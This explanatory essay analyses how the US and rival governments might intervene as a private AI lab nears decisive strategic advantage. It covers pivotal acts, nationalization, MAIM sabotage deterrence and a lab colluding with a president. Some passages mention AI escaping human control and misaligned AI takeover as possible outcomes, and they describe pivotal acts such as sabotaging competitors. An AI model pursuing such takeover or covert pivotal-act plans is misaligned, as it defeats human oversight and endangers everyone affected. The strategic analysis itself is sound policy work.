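# How governments would respond to a private AI company nearing decisive strategic advantage

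## The question: could a private lab end the period of AI danger before governments step in?

Private companies known as labs build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are at the frontier in late 2026. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, also includes xAI among the American companies that a government takeover would involve. China has strong labs too.

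Many researchers, some of them at AI companies, expect AI to surpass people at most intellectual work, including building better AI. They worry that such a system could escape its makers' control, or that somebody could use it to do enormous harm. If they are right, a dangerous period begins once these systems become possible and lasts until something stops careless or hostile groups from building them. Governments could end it by treaty or by law. Some plans instead call for a lab-led exit, in which a careful company gets far enough ahead of everyone else to end the danger itself.

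A private lab could end the period of AI danger only if governments left it alone for long enough, and two kinds of government have reasons not to. The host government has legal authority where the lab operates. For most frontier labs, this is the United States, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A rival government is a foreign one that would lose power if the lab or its host came out far ahead. For an American lab, the obvious rival is China.

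### What counts as a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". He treated the ability to dominate as separate from the willingness to do so. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale argues that the two belong together, since a weapon its owner would never fire hardly counts as an advantage. Pimpale's test is whether the actor could, alone and with plausible political will, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own.

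The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating an enemy may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. A country that could destroy its rival but would be ruined in return does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

The closest historical case is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945, which readers debated in *Superintelligence 7*, Grace's (2014) online discussion of Bostrom's chapter. One reader thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities in the first year and kept replenishing its stock. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and factories in 1941 and 1942, and would more likely have overrun the rest of Europe. Grace added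 that even if the country could have done it, any small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard. A private lab is much closer to that small group because, unlike a state, it doesn't already have an army, a territory and a tax base to help it use a superweapon.

A commercial lead is far smaller than any of this. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if its productivity rose a thousandfold, and that a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Labs in 2026 spend many times that budget, so they would need a smaller multiple, but still a very large one. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to lose its assets to force than to start taking other people's without serious repercussions,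 unless a rapid jump in ability caught the world by surprise.

A lead over rival labs does not amount to a decisive advantage either. A company might have a model that no competitor could match for six months and still depend on a power supplier, a data center landlord and the courts of its host country. Critics of the concept, whose objections Pimpale collects, doubt that intelligence turns easily into military strength. They argue that new weapons require energy and physical experiments and may fail in the field, that the victim may still be able to retaliate, and that the secrets may leak before the weapons make a difference.

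### The approach to that point

A lab that already had a decisive strategic advantage could by definition defeat its own government, so it would not need the government's permission to proceed. The open question is whether the government would let a lab get that far, given that there is a period when the lab is strong enough to cause alarm but too weak to resist.

How long that stretch lasts depends partly on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes weeks or months and a slow one takes years. That length matters relative to the government's reaction time, which is how long the government needs to notice a development, decide what to do and enforce the decision.

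Concealment matters more to a lab than to a state. Pimpale separates capabilities that work in public from those that work only in secret. A country can gain from showing off its nuclear weapons, but an AI lab's secret drone swarm has value only while the state does not know about it. Labs have some room for secrecy through internal deployment, which means using a model for their own research before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. But a lab can easily lose control of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model.

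### Forms a lab-led exit could take

The most aggressive way for a lab to end the danger would be a single act that stops dangerous projects everywhere else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, named this a pivotal act. In a 2021 debate with Ngo, he said he expected that after the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do), there would be at best three months to two years in which only a very few actors had one. He thought somebody would have to use that time to make sure that later builders could not destroy the world. To convey how much power this would take, he gave the example, which he did not propose carrying out, of building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which AI runs.

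*Pivotal Act Intentions* (Critch, 2022), which argues against the idea, lists other methods: breaking into competitors' computers and destroying their data, sending out tiny robots to wreck hardware, running automated media campaigns that get rivals shut down by legal means, or demonstrating such powers and making threats. None of these requires foreign cooperation. Their material needs vary a good deal. Pimpale notes that a bioweapon requires a laboratory, while a cyberweapon requires only a computer. All of them require a very capable AI that reliably does what its operators intend, and staff willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary.

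Critch expects the plan to leak through staff, who quit, join other companies and take their knowledge of the lab's intention with them, so outsiders could learn of it long before the lab could carry it out. Everyone would notice the act itself. One commenter under the essay argued that every government on Earth would then regard the lab as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories, so the lab would have to beat the world's armies and in effect become a government. Another replied that a pivotal act need not anger governments (AI-written propaganda might not), and that a lone actor was still far more likely to succeed than all the major governments acting together. Critch answered that this calculation leaves out the fear and panic that the preparations would cause. The disagreement is largely about secrecy, because a lab whose preparations leaked would face hostile governments before it had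 any means to resist them, while a lab that kept them hidden would have to survive only the aftermath.

A quieter plan is to use a technical lead for safety work. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of two researchers' rough draft, assumes a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead. The company trains stronger models until they are generally capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. It then pauses, uses most of its lead to make those models trustworthy, and puts them in charge of everything that follows, including the design of their successors.

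This takes months, and people who have thought hard about it would like years. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, allows a company on its own two to nine months of lead, compared with one to three years if the US government secures the time and ten years with strong international cooperation. A comment on *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, asks for more than three years between having AIs fit to take over from people and having to build much stronger ones to stay competitive. That is over four times the longest lead Greenblatt gives a lone company. So a lab that takes the danger seriously has its own reason to ask a government for time, and the roadmap lists persuading governments among the ways to get it. Even then, the roadmap calls a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of its plan.

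The plan needs computing capacity, safety researchers, a great deal of AI labour through internal deployment, and good security, because the company would lose its lead if thieves copied the weights. The plan would probably be less visible to outsiders than a pivotal act. A pause would look like a leading company that had stopped releasing better models but kept its data centres running at full load.

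A lab does not end the danger just by using up its lead, because its competitors are still catching up. The roadmap describes four ways the danger could end: the lab shares a safety method that is easy to adopt, outraces all its competitors, gets them stopped by regulation, or sabotages them. Regulation needs a government's consent. Sabotage is a pivotal act, and outracing everyone means acquiring the advantage that governments would fear. Only sharing a safety method avoids conflict with the state, and nobody knows yet whether such a method exists.

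Other proposals have the lab build the system but give up some or all control of it. In Bostrom's open global investment model, people and governments around the world, including strategic rivals, could buy shares in an AGI company, with any one country limited to perhaps 20%. Cooperating governments would help the company reach AGI first and with a big lead. The plan needs foreign cooperation from the start, and it could hardly be quick, because the shares will reassure buyers only if they invest before the system exists. The company also couldn't keep the project secret, because it would have to invite foreign governments to invest.

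The roadmap also considers a lab that stops, lets competitors overtake it and gives them its safety work, which it calls "self immolation". This requires no lead or secrecy, but the authors doubt that any chief executive would agree to it. Another option is to pass the task to emulated human minds running at computer speed. With very low confidence, the authors estimate that this would take three to five years, possibly trillions of dollars and the use of government powers, and they consider it almost hopeless for a company working alone.

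All of these plans start from a frontier model, and developing one leaves evidence. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AI research "requires only a personal computer" and would therefore be hard to monitor (quoted in Carrigan 2023, *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*). That no longer holds at the frontier, where labs depend on cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals. Their suppliers also talk to officials. According to press reports relayed by The Cairo Review, Amazon Web Services alerted the US government in 2026 to a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

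### A ladder of intervention

A government that wants a say in this has a range of options, which The Cairo Review arranges as an escalation in four stages.

- Visibility: the government learns what the lab is building. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, evaluates models that labs submit voluntarily.
- Conditional permission: the government has a say in whether, or on what terms, the lab may train or release a model. In mid-2026 US officials had access to Fable 5 temporarily restricted.
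- Operational integration: the lab's work becomes part of the state's work. The US National Security Agency has reportedly used Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers placed inside the agency.
- Takeover: the government owns the lab or commands it directly. No frontier lab has gone through this. An example from another industry is 2008, when the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives.

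Takeover is also known as hard nationalization. In soft nationalization, the company stays in private hands while the state gains growing control over it through contracts, rules, access rights and threats. The three lower rungs are all forms of soft nationalization, and several can apply to a lab at once, as they did to Anthropic in 2026. Bostrom's 2014 passage went straight to takeover, with a promising project "promptly nationalized" once experts believed that superintelligence was near. Carrigan finds this politically naive, partly because it treats technology firms as if they were not already tied into the national security system.

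A government could prevent a lab from ending the period of AI danger without taking full control of the company. If the lab planned a pivotal act that relied on surprise, government monitoring could be enough to ruin it. A company that meant to use its lead for safety work could lose the chance if its models became part of military operations and the military, as its main customer, wanted the next model on schedule. Selling a fifth of an AGI company to a strategic rival would require government permission from the start.

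The evidence on how far up the ladder governments would go, and how soon, comes from very different sources. Some of it is strategic argument, including the case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. American law sets out what the host government may do to a lab on paper, and history has cases of governments taking over private technology at home and stealing or sabotaging it abroad. The conduct of Washington and Beijing in 2025 and 2026 is more direct evidence, as is the record of what officials can see inside a lab, though neither government has yet faced a company close to a decisive advantage. Models of AI progress help compare how fast takeoff would be with how fast governments could react. The only sources that cover a company reaching that point are invented ones,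 namely written scenarios and tabletop exercises, which are games in which people play governments, labs and others in an imagined crisis.

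## Arguments that a host government would step in, and that it would not

In 2014 Bostrom predicted that a government would nationalize any project on its own territory that seemed close to takeoff. He thought a powerful state might also try to acquire projects abroad through espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or conquest. If it couldn't acquire a foreign project, it might destroy it, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent.

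In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls it an "insane proposition" that the US government would let a startup develop superintelligence. He expects the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government AGI project to be running by 2027 or 2028. In his forecast, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, but he doesn't expect the government to own the labs. He suggests an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the state.

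His forecast of a merged national project has up to two years left to come true, but events so far are a long way from it. By the start of December 2026, the labs had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, and Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for oversight, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

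Cheng and Katzke, in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model for government control of AI, because the AI industry of 2024 had more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, unlike nuclear research in 1941. They list thirteen sets of policy levers, ranging from reporting rules and resident inspectors to government board seats, golden shares (special shares that carry a veto) and a complete buyout. They expect officials to use these one by one as national security seems to require, and to take over completely only as a last resort.

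The three predictions differ on the form intervention would take, but in all of them the lab does not get to decide alone. This requires the government to learn what the lab is doing in time, see it as a matter of national security, have the means to act, and be willing to use them. The lab must also be unable to refuse. If these five conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But they are correlated, because a government that sees AI as a security matter will also monitor the lab more closely and be more willing to intervene despite the drawbacks. A condition that is unmet at first can also be met later, so the lab needs at least one to stay unmet until its plan is complete.

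### Learning about it in time

Bostrom himself had doubts about whether a host government would step in. Intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for AI projects in 2014, and they could miss one even after they started looking. Some breakthroughs are hard to forecast, and officials might be too rigid to understand what they were seeing. The topic might become taboo through association with hype or charlatans, and industry groups might lobby to keep it quiet. Even if the agencies judged a project correctly, political leaders might not listen.

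Officials can no longer plausibly claim to be unaware of the general danger from AI. Axios reported that on a single day in November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published warnings that AI could slip out of human control, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a call for a global pact to prevent it. But officials who know about the general danger could still miss the month in which one particular lab pulls ahead.

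Aschenbrenner offers two historical comparisons for how quickly governments would react. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in charge took Covid seriously, and within weeks the United States had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The American response to the possibility of an atomic bomb was much slower. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, and the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months, and the full-scale effort began only that December.

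Greenblatt puts a lone lab's lead at two to nine months. A government that moved as fast as it did in the Covid response would act before that lead ended, but one that moved at the speed of the bomb project would act too late. Covid is the weaker comparison if the lab keeps its best model to itself, because the deaths and stock market crash of 2020 were public, while an AI running inside a private data center might cause no visible harm until very late.

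Cheng and Katzke have a partial answer to this. In discussion of their essay, they considered a period of perhaps three to five years in which policymakers slowly come to share the concerns of AI safety researchers, and they expected officials to use some of the levers available to them during that time. Worries about hacking or bioweapons would be enough to make an official want inspectors at an AI company, even if that official didn't believe in superintelligence, and the inspectors would still be there when stranger problems arose.

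### Seeing it as a security problem

Aschenbrenner's claim is probably the strongest of the five. He argues that superintelligence would make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that officials would realize this after a frightening demonstration, such as an AI helping a novice make a bioweapon or hacking critical systems by itself.

The Cairo Review names four triggers that could push Washington to make a lab's work part of the state's own, or to go further:

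- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if the lab admits that a general release would be unsafe.
- Officials lose visibility, because they learn too late about a training run or a jump in capability, or have no independent way to evaluate it.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models for work such as cyber operations or targeting, and so demands assured access and the right to override the company.
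- A geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, appears to threaten the American lead.

A lab that is close to ending the period of danger has, almost by definition, set off the first of these. If it got there quietly, it has also set off the second. It could avoid the third by refusing military work, but that would mean a fight with the Pentagon like the one Anthropic had in 2026. It has no control over the fourth.

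Officials could also step in to protect a lab rather than restrain it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier labs. It notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't defend its weights against a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and that public discovery of such spying is fairly likely to be what finally prompts the government to act. A careful lab would find it hard to reject this security argument for government involvement.

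Others argue that AI is much less like a bomb than these writers suppose. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that most military technologies are not like the atomic bomb. If AI is a general input to many weapons, the government can keep the weapons secret without controlling the whole AI industry. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, also rejects the nuclear comparison, because his chips are used in video games, logistics and medical imaging. The Cairo Review warns that the comparison could be self-fulfilling, because lab leaders who describe their product as close to a weapon are making the case for state control of it.

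That objection is strong for a lab whose model is somewhat better than everyone else's, but weak for a lab near a decisive strategic advantage, because at that point whoever directs the AI has the military power. Cheng and Katzke's hypothetical scenarios suggest the same thing. In two of them, set in 2027 and 2029, foreign countries poach American researchers and China builds drone swarms, and the US government responds with travel restrictions, security clearances and board seats. In the third, set in 2035, a small biotech startup finds that its AI can design viruses to target particular ethnic groups. The government buys all the shares, takes over the staff and keeps the technology. The startup is cheap to buy and has one terrifying capability. A frontier lab close to a decisive advantage would be at least as terrifying, but much more expensive to buy.

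### Control costs less than ownership

A government would find it hard to take over a big lab. The Cairo Review expects slow disputes over compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and the constitution. Cheng and Katzke add that some labs belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion that have built their long-term plans around frontier models, and that their shareholders would fight a takeover.

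None of this makes a lab-led exit much more likely, because the government can get most of what it wants without owning the lab. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that the US government usually owns no part of its defense contractors but still exerts a great deal of control over them. It is their main buyer, decides who gets a security clearance, places its own employees in their facilities, and can order them to put government work first. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that current law already appears adequate for taking control of AGI if officials take the technology seriously, and that informal monitoring and steering are easy to start and can grow as AGI gets closer.

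A government may have the power to step in but be unable to use it well. When officials restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, nobody had clear authority over the release of a frontier model, and The Cairo Review concludes that intelligence agencies, White House officials, cloud providers and labs improvised the decision together. The model was restricted even though the agencies disagreed, which suggests that a lab could not rely on disagreement among agencies to prevent intervention. The article predicts that each such dispute will lead to calls for more authority.

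Speed is the harder limit on government intervention. Bostrom compares a fast takeoff to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their judgment because drafting and vetting regulations takes too long. To influence a lab this way, the government would already need people inside it or a standing task force that meets its leaders regularly. If it had neither when the takeoff began, it would be left with crude options, such as ordering a shutdown or seizing the company.

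### Whether officials would want to

Some people in Washington oppose intervention on free-market grounds. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes full government ownership as well as equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, which he counts as "soft" nationalization. He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, instead of letting competition determine what works. He would address the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, called Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for public ownership a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization.

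Trump has considered public stakes in AI companies, and others also support some kind of state ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't hold. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning.

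Most of these people are worried about wealth, jobs or democracy, and their proposals would apply to labs that are far from a decisive advantage. The pressure would grow as an AI company became more successful. Bostrom thinks AGI companies could be more exposed to expropriation than defense firms are, because they might make enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame them for mass unemployment. Defense firms protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in politically important districts. An AI company could also lobby and hire former officials, but it would have fewer jobs to offer those districts.

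Dependence on the labs gives officials a reason for restraint, since an economy that runs on a company's models would suffer if the government crippled the company. A lab can also point out that China would benefit. Heavy-handed control might push foreign customers toward Chinese models that they can download and run themselves. These are good arguments against shutting a lab down, but much weaker ones against controlling it. A military that relies on a model has more reason than anyone to want a veto over what the company does with it.

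A lab that planned to pause and use its lead for safety work could find that the government stepped in to make it go faster. Cheng and Katzke expected in 2024 that the United States would not slow frontier AI without an international agreement that included China. Aschenbrenner, writing the same year, was more hopeful. He thought that labs would have to coordinate to use some of their lead for safety work, and that a government project was the way to get them to do it. Which expectation is right would depend on whether the president feared China more than the AI.

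The labs have said they want the state involved. Cassel, in *Sam Altman wonders*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though Altman does not seem to think this likely and calls for a close partnership instead. In late November 2026 Amodei suggested that the government have authority to block training runs and releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. So far most of the reluctance has come from the government. Ya Libnan reports that Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules too expensive for startups but not for giants. Whatever their motives, executives who have asked for a government veto will find it awkward to object if the government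 uses it on their companies.

### A president who sides with the lab

The discussion so far has treated the government as a single actor with an interest in keeping private companies in check. But the people in charge might prefer to have the company as a partner.

Aschenbrenner thinks that the head of a private lab with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government without the help of the lab's employees, most of whom AI would have replaced by then. He takes this as a reason to put the technology under the government's chain of command. The same reasoning applies to a president. Seizing power today requires the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, many of whom may refuse. Bostrom notes that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, and so might lend itself to coups. If AI did those jobs, a president would no longer need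 the cooperation of the people who do them now.

A lab and a president could each offer the other a lot. The president could shield the company from regulators and hostile agencies, and help it get chips and electricity. The company could give the president early or exclusive use of its best models. Milder exchanges of this kind are ordinary politics. For example, OpenAI considered giving the US government a 5% stake, which Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) describes as a move that could improve relations with the Trump administration. A publicly reported minority stake is very far from a coup, but it shows that a lab may approach the executive as a possible ally and that the terms are negotiable.

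Aschenbrenner replies that constitutional checks on the military have worked for centuries, including generals who refuse illegal orders. He would add Senate confirmation for the project's key officials. Secrecy could defeat some of these checks. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Generals are also a weaker check when AI systems carry out the orders. Forethought, a research group, recommends in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the people with the most power over superintelligence be responsible, competent and accountable. It gives politicians and AI company chief executives as examples, so it seems to have both sides of such a deal in mind.

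This possibility weakens the prediction that the government would step in, because the president's agencies might leave the lab alone, and Congress and the courts might not find out. It gives little support to the idea of a lab-led exit, though, because the lab's partner, the president, would have his own plans for the technology.

### Saying no to the government

A lab that still depends on a landlord, a power supplier and the courts has few ways to refuse government control. At first, its best defense is its staff. The government can take over a building full of computers, but it can't easily make researchers do good work, and a lab whose staff walked out could fall behind within months. This defense weakens as AI does more of the research. By the time the lab is close to ending the period of danger, the government may need only the weights, the chips and a few dozen people who understand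 them.

Under Bostrom's open global investment model, the company would build stronger defenses against expropriation in advance. It would use the legal devices that multinationals already use for this purpose and spread its data centers across several countries. If the United States broke its promises, foreign governments could seize the data centers in their territory. Wide shareholding would also give powerful people at home and abroad a personal reason to defend the company's property rights. These measures deter a takeover by giving the government more to lose, so they are least reliable against a president who believes that the country's survival is at stake. The host government could still regulate the company, for example by stopping it from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards.

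### Three imagined labs

If a lab announced that its newest system could do the work of its whole research staff and that it was nine months ahead of everyone else, officials could hardly avoid treating this as a security matter, even if the lab planned to pause and use its lead for safety work. Their first reaction might still be slow or skeptical. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that when Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in late 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", members of Congress responded with calls for a pause and a ban. Such measures are harder to pass than to call for. After so many warnings from AI companies, some officials would suspect a sales pitch. Others would ask for a demonstration, and then ask to place people inside the lab. The company would probably keep its owners and name but lose the sole right to decide when the pause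 ends. Because it had announced its lead, it would at least be negotiating before anyone was angry with it.

A second lab has the same system and tells nobody. It releases weaker models on the usual schedule and uses the strong one for its own research. This works for a while, and for the whole nine months if officials take as long as they did over the bomb. The lab has to keep the secret from its cloud provider, its military customers and foreign spies. Its own people also have to stay quiet, which looks unlikely. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, so doubts about unreleased models already reach journalists. When the government finds out, it learns about the capability and the concealment together, and it has good reason to assume the worst about the lab's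 plans. I expect the harshest response here, possibly including the outright takeover that Cheng and Katzke treat as a last resort, so hiding makes sense only if the lab can finish before anyone notices.

The third lab tells the president and almost nobody else. If he is alarmed, he can put the project under military command within days, with the company's cooperation and no public debate. He can also protect it from interference if he is tempted by the power it offers, and the lab may then get further than the other two without being stopped. But the lab no longer decides when to pause or how the system is used. If the president wants new weapons before the safety work is done, the lab can't appeal to Congress or the public without revealing what it has been doing. It also has to hope that the president leaves office in the usual way and that his successor honors the arrangement.

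## Arguments about what rival governments would do: deterrence, sabotage and preventive war

A lab with a president's support would still have to deal with foreign governments. Beijing can't put inspectors inside an American company or deny its staff security clearances, so it lacks most of Washington's quiet tools. Beijing's options range from talks to war, and the more forceful ones are more likely to provoke retaliation.

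### A rival's options, from talks to war

Suppose an American lab keeps copies of its weights in several places and spreads its computing over a dozen data centers, some of them rented.

A rival's least risky option is to bargain. It could press the host government to stop the project and offer to slow its own work in return. The deal, if the host enforced it, would cover every data center and every copy of the model's weights, and bombing could not reach all of them. A rival might also share its intelligence with the host. If the lab is hiding its best model, foreign spies may find out before domestic regulators do, and telling Washington could stop the work faster than an attack.

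Economic pressure is slower. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, lists tools such as tariffs, visa bans, limits on financial transactions, full embargoes and cutting off advanced chips. He has in mind a coalition enforcing safety standards, but a rival could use some of them alone. They would hurt the host country's economy more than the lab, which already has its chips and may need only a few more months.

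Espionage could do much more damage to the lab's plan. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model. Theft would leave the lab running but wipe out much of its lead. A company that meant to spend nine months on safety work would face a foreign government that had the same model and no plans to pause. Keeping many copies of the weights protects them from destruction but also makes them easier to steal.

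Covert sabotage means damaging the project without admitting it, for example by interfering with training. It would probably delay the project rather than end it, since the staff would still know how to build the model and could restore it from a copy. Delay matters to a lab whose plan depends on a lead, because its competitors keep working. Karl Mueller, a political scientist who also wrote a chapter of the RAND collection, notes that attackers might target researchers and investors as well as machines.

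A strike on data centers would be an open attack on the host country. It wouldn't destroy every copy of the weights, and the company could rent or build computers elsewhere. But a lab that relies on thousands of AI systems to do its research would be slowed by losing even half its computing power. War could in principle destroy the whole industry, including the power supply and chip plants that a lab would need to start again. It is the only option that could do this without the host's consent, but in a war between nuclear powers the attacker could lose its own cities.

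### How sabotage is supposed to produce restraint

The idea of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), whose name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt used to run Google.

The argument is that if only one country had superintelligence, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, perhaps including weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. Other countries couldn't rely on its promise to use the technology peacefully, so they would treat the project as a threat to their survival. They could disable it by hacking or, if necessary, by force, and would do so. The leading country would expect to lose its project before it succeeded, so it would hold back or negotiate limits that both sides could check.

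For deterrence to work, rivals must be able to see when a project becomes dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose watching mainly for an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without people rather than research people do with AI's help. The signs would include chips, data centers and what a lab's scientists are doing.

The project must also stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centers are too big and hot to hide easily underground, that security at most labs is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Under the MAIM proposal, countries would preserve this vulnerability, build data centers far from cities, avoid hardening them in ways that look like preparation for a breakout, and agree in advance on a ladder of responses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*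 (2025) describes MAIM as a possible default outcome but says it would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's work.

Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think it matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

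This is a problem for a lab that plans to use its lead for safety work. Once the lab's AI systems had taken over its research, a foreign intelligence agency would see what looked like an intelligence recursion. The lab could explain that its AIs were working on safety, but a company trying to dominate the world would say the same.

### Criticisms of MAIM and the replies

Wildeford and Delaney think setting red lines is a basic problem. Everyone recognizes a nuclear launch, but AI improves in small steps, and a country that tolerates each step may never find one that justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge number of AIs designing the next generation without human involvement would clearly justify disruption. They add that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring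 a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

The reply is convincing for the extreme case but less so for the gradual steps leading up to it. A lab can give its AIs a little more of the research every month, and a rival would have to decide how much is too much. In June 2026, Anthropic published an essay about its models getting closer to improving themselves without people, according to The Cairo Review.

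Even with a clear red line, it is hard to tell whether a rival has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress. The R1 model, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, surprised officials in Washington partly because it had needed much less computing power than American models. Progress may come in bursts that spies notice too late, and the work is spread over many labs and sites. A country that discovers spying on its project also can't tell whether the aim is to monitor the project or to steal it.

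The same article describes two ways this could go wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage the effort. China might then retaliate. Or American agencies might miss a new kind of model, and China would get superintelligence first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, which at least proposes transparency and inspections to reduce them. This defends MAIM as a policy but does little to support the prediction that rivals will hold back. The more important point for American labs is that, according to AI Frontiers, China can probably infiltrate Western labs more easily than the United States can infiltrate Chinese ones. American labs therefore shouldn't assume their progress is hidden from Beijing.

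Rapid AI self-improvement could still protect the company. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that the process could take days or weeks, too little time for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

Sabotage may also lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China would be taking an enormous risk by sabotaging a US project. They describe an alternative strategy, which they call risky, in which the United States hardens and hides its projects and promises massive retaliation for any attack. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a different problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going.

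Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would help even then, because the racing country would have to spend heavily on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. I find this answer only partly satisfying for states, but the original objection is weaker for a company. A lab that abandons its most advanced project can still sell its existing models, which it couldn't do if its data centers had burned down. The lab's investors and cloud providers would also have reasons to stop well before a government would.

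The last major criticism is that a lab can disperse its computing. Wildeford and Delaney expect training to move to other sites after an attack, and new methods may reduce the need for large sites. A commenter under their essay, writing as a MAIM co-author, replied that all large-scale development at the time was vulnerable to severe disruption. The commenter added that states which valued the arrangement might agree to keep their computing centralized. A state that agreed to this would have to force its private companies to comply.

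Hiding and hardening a lab may not make it safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Better protection stops the milder attacks first, so a frightened rival has to choose between doing nothing and doing something drastic.

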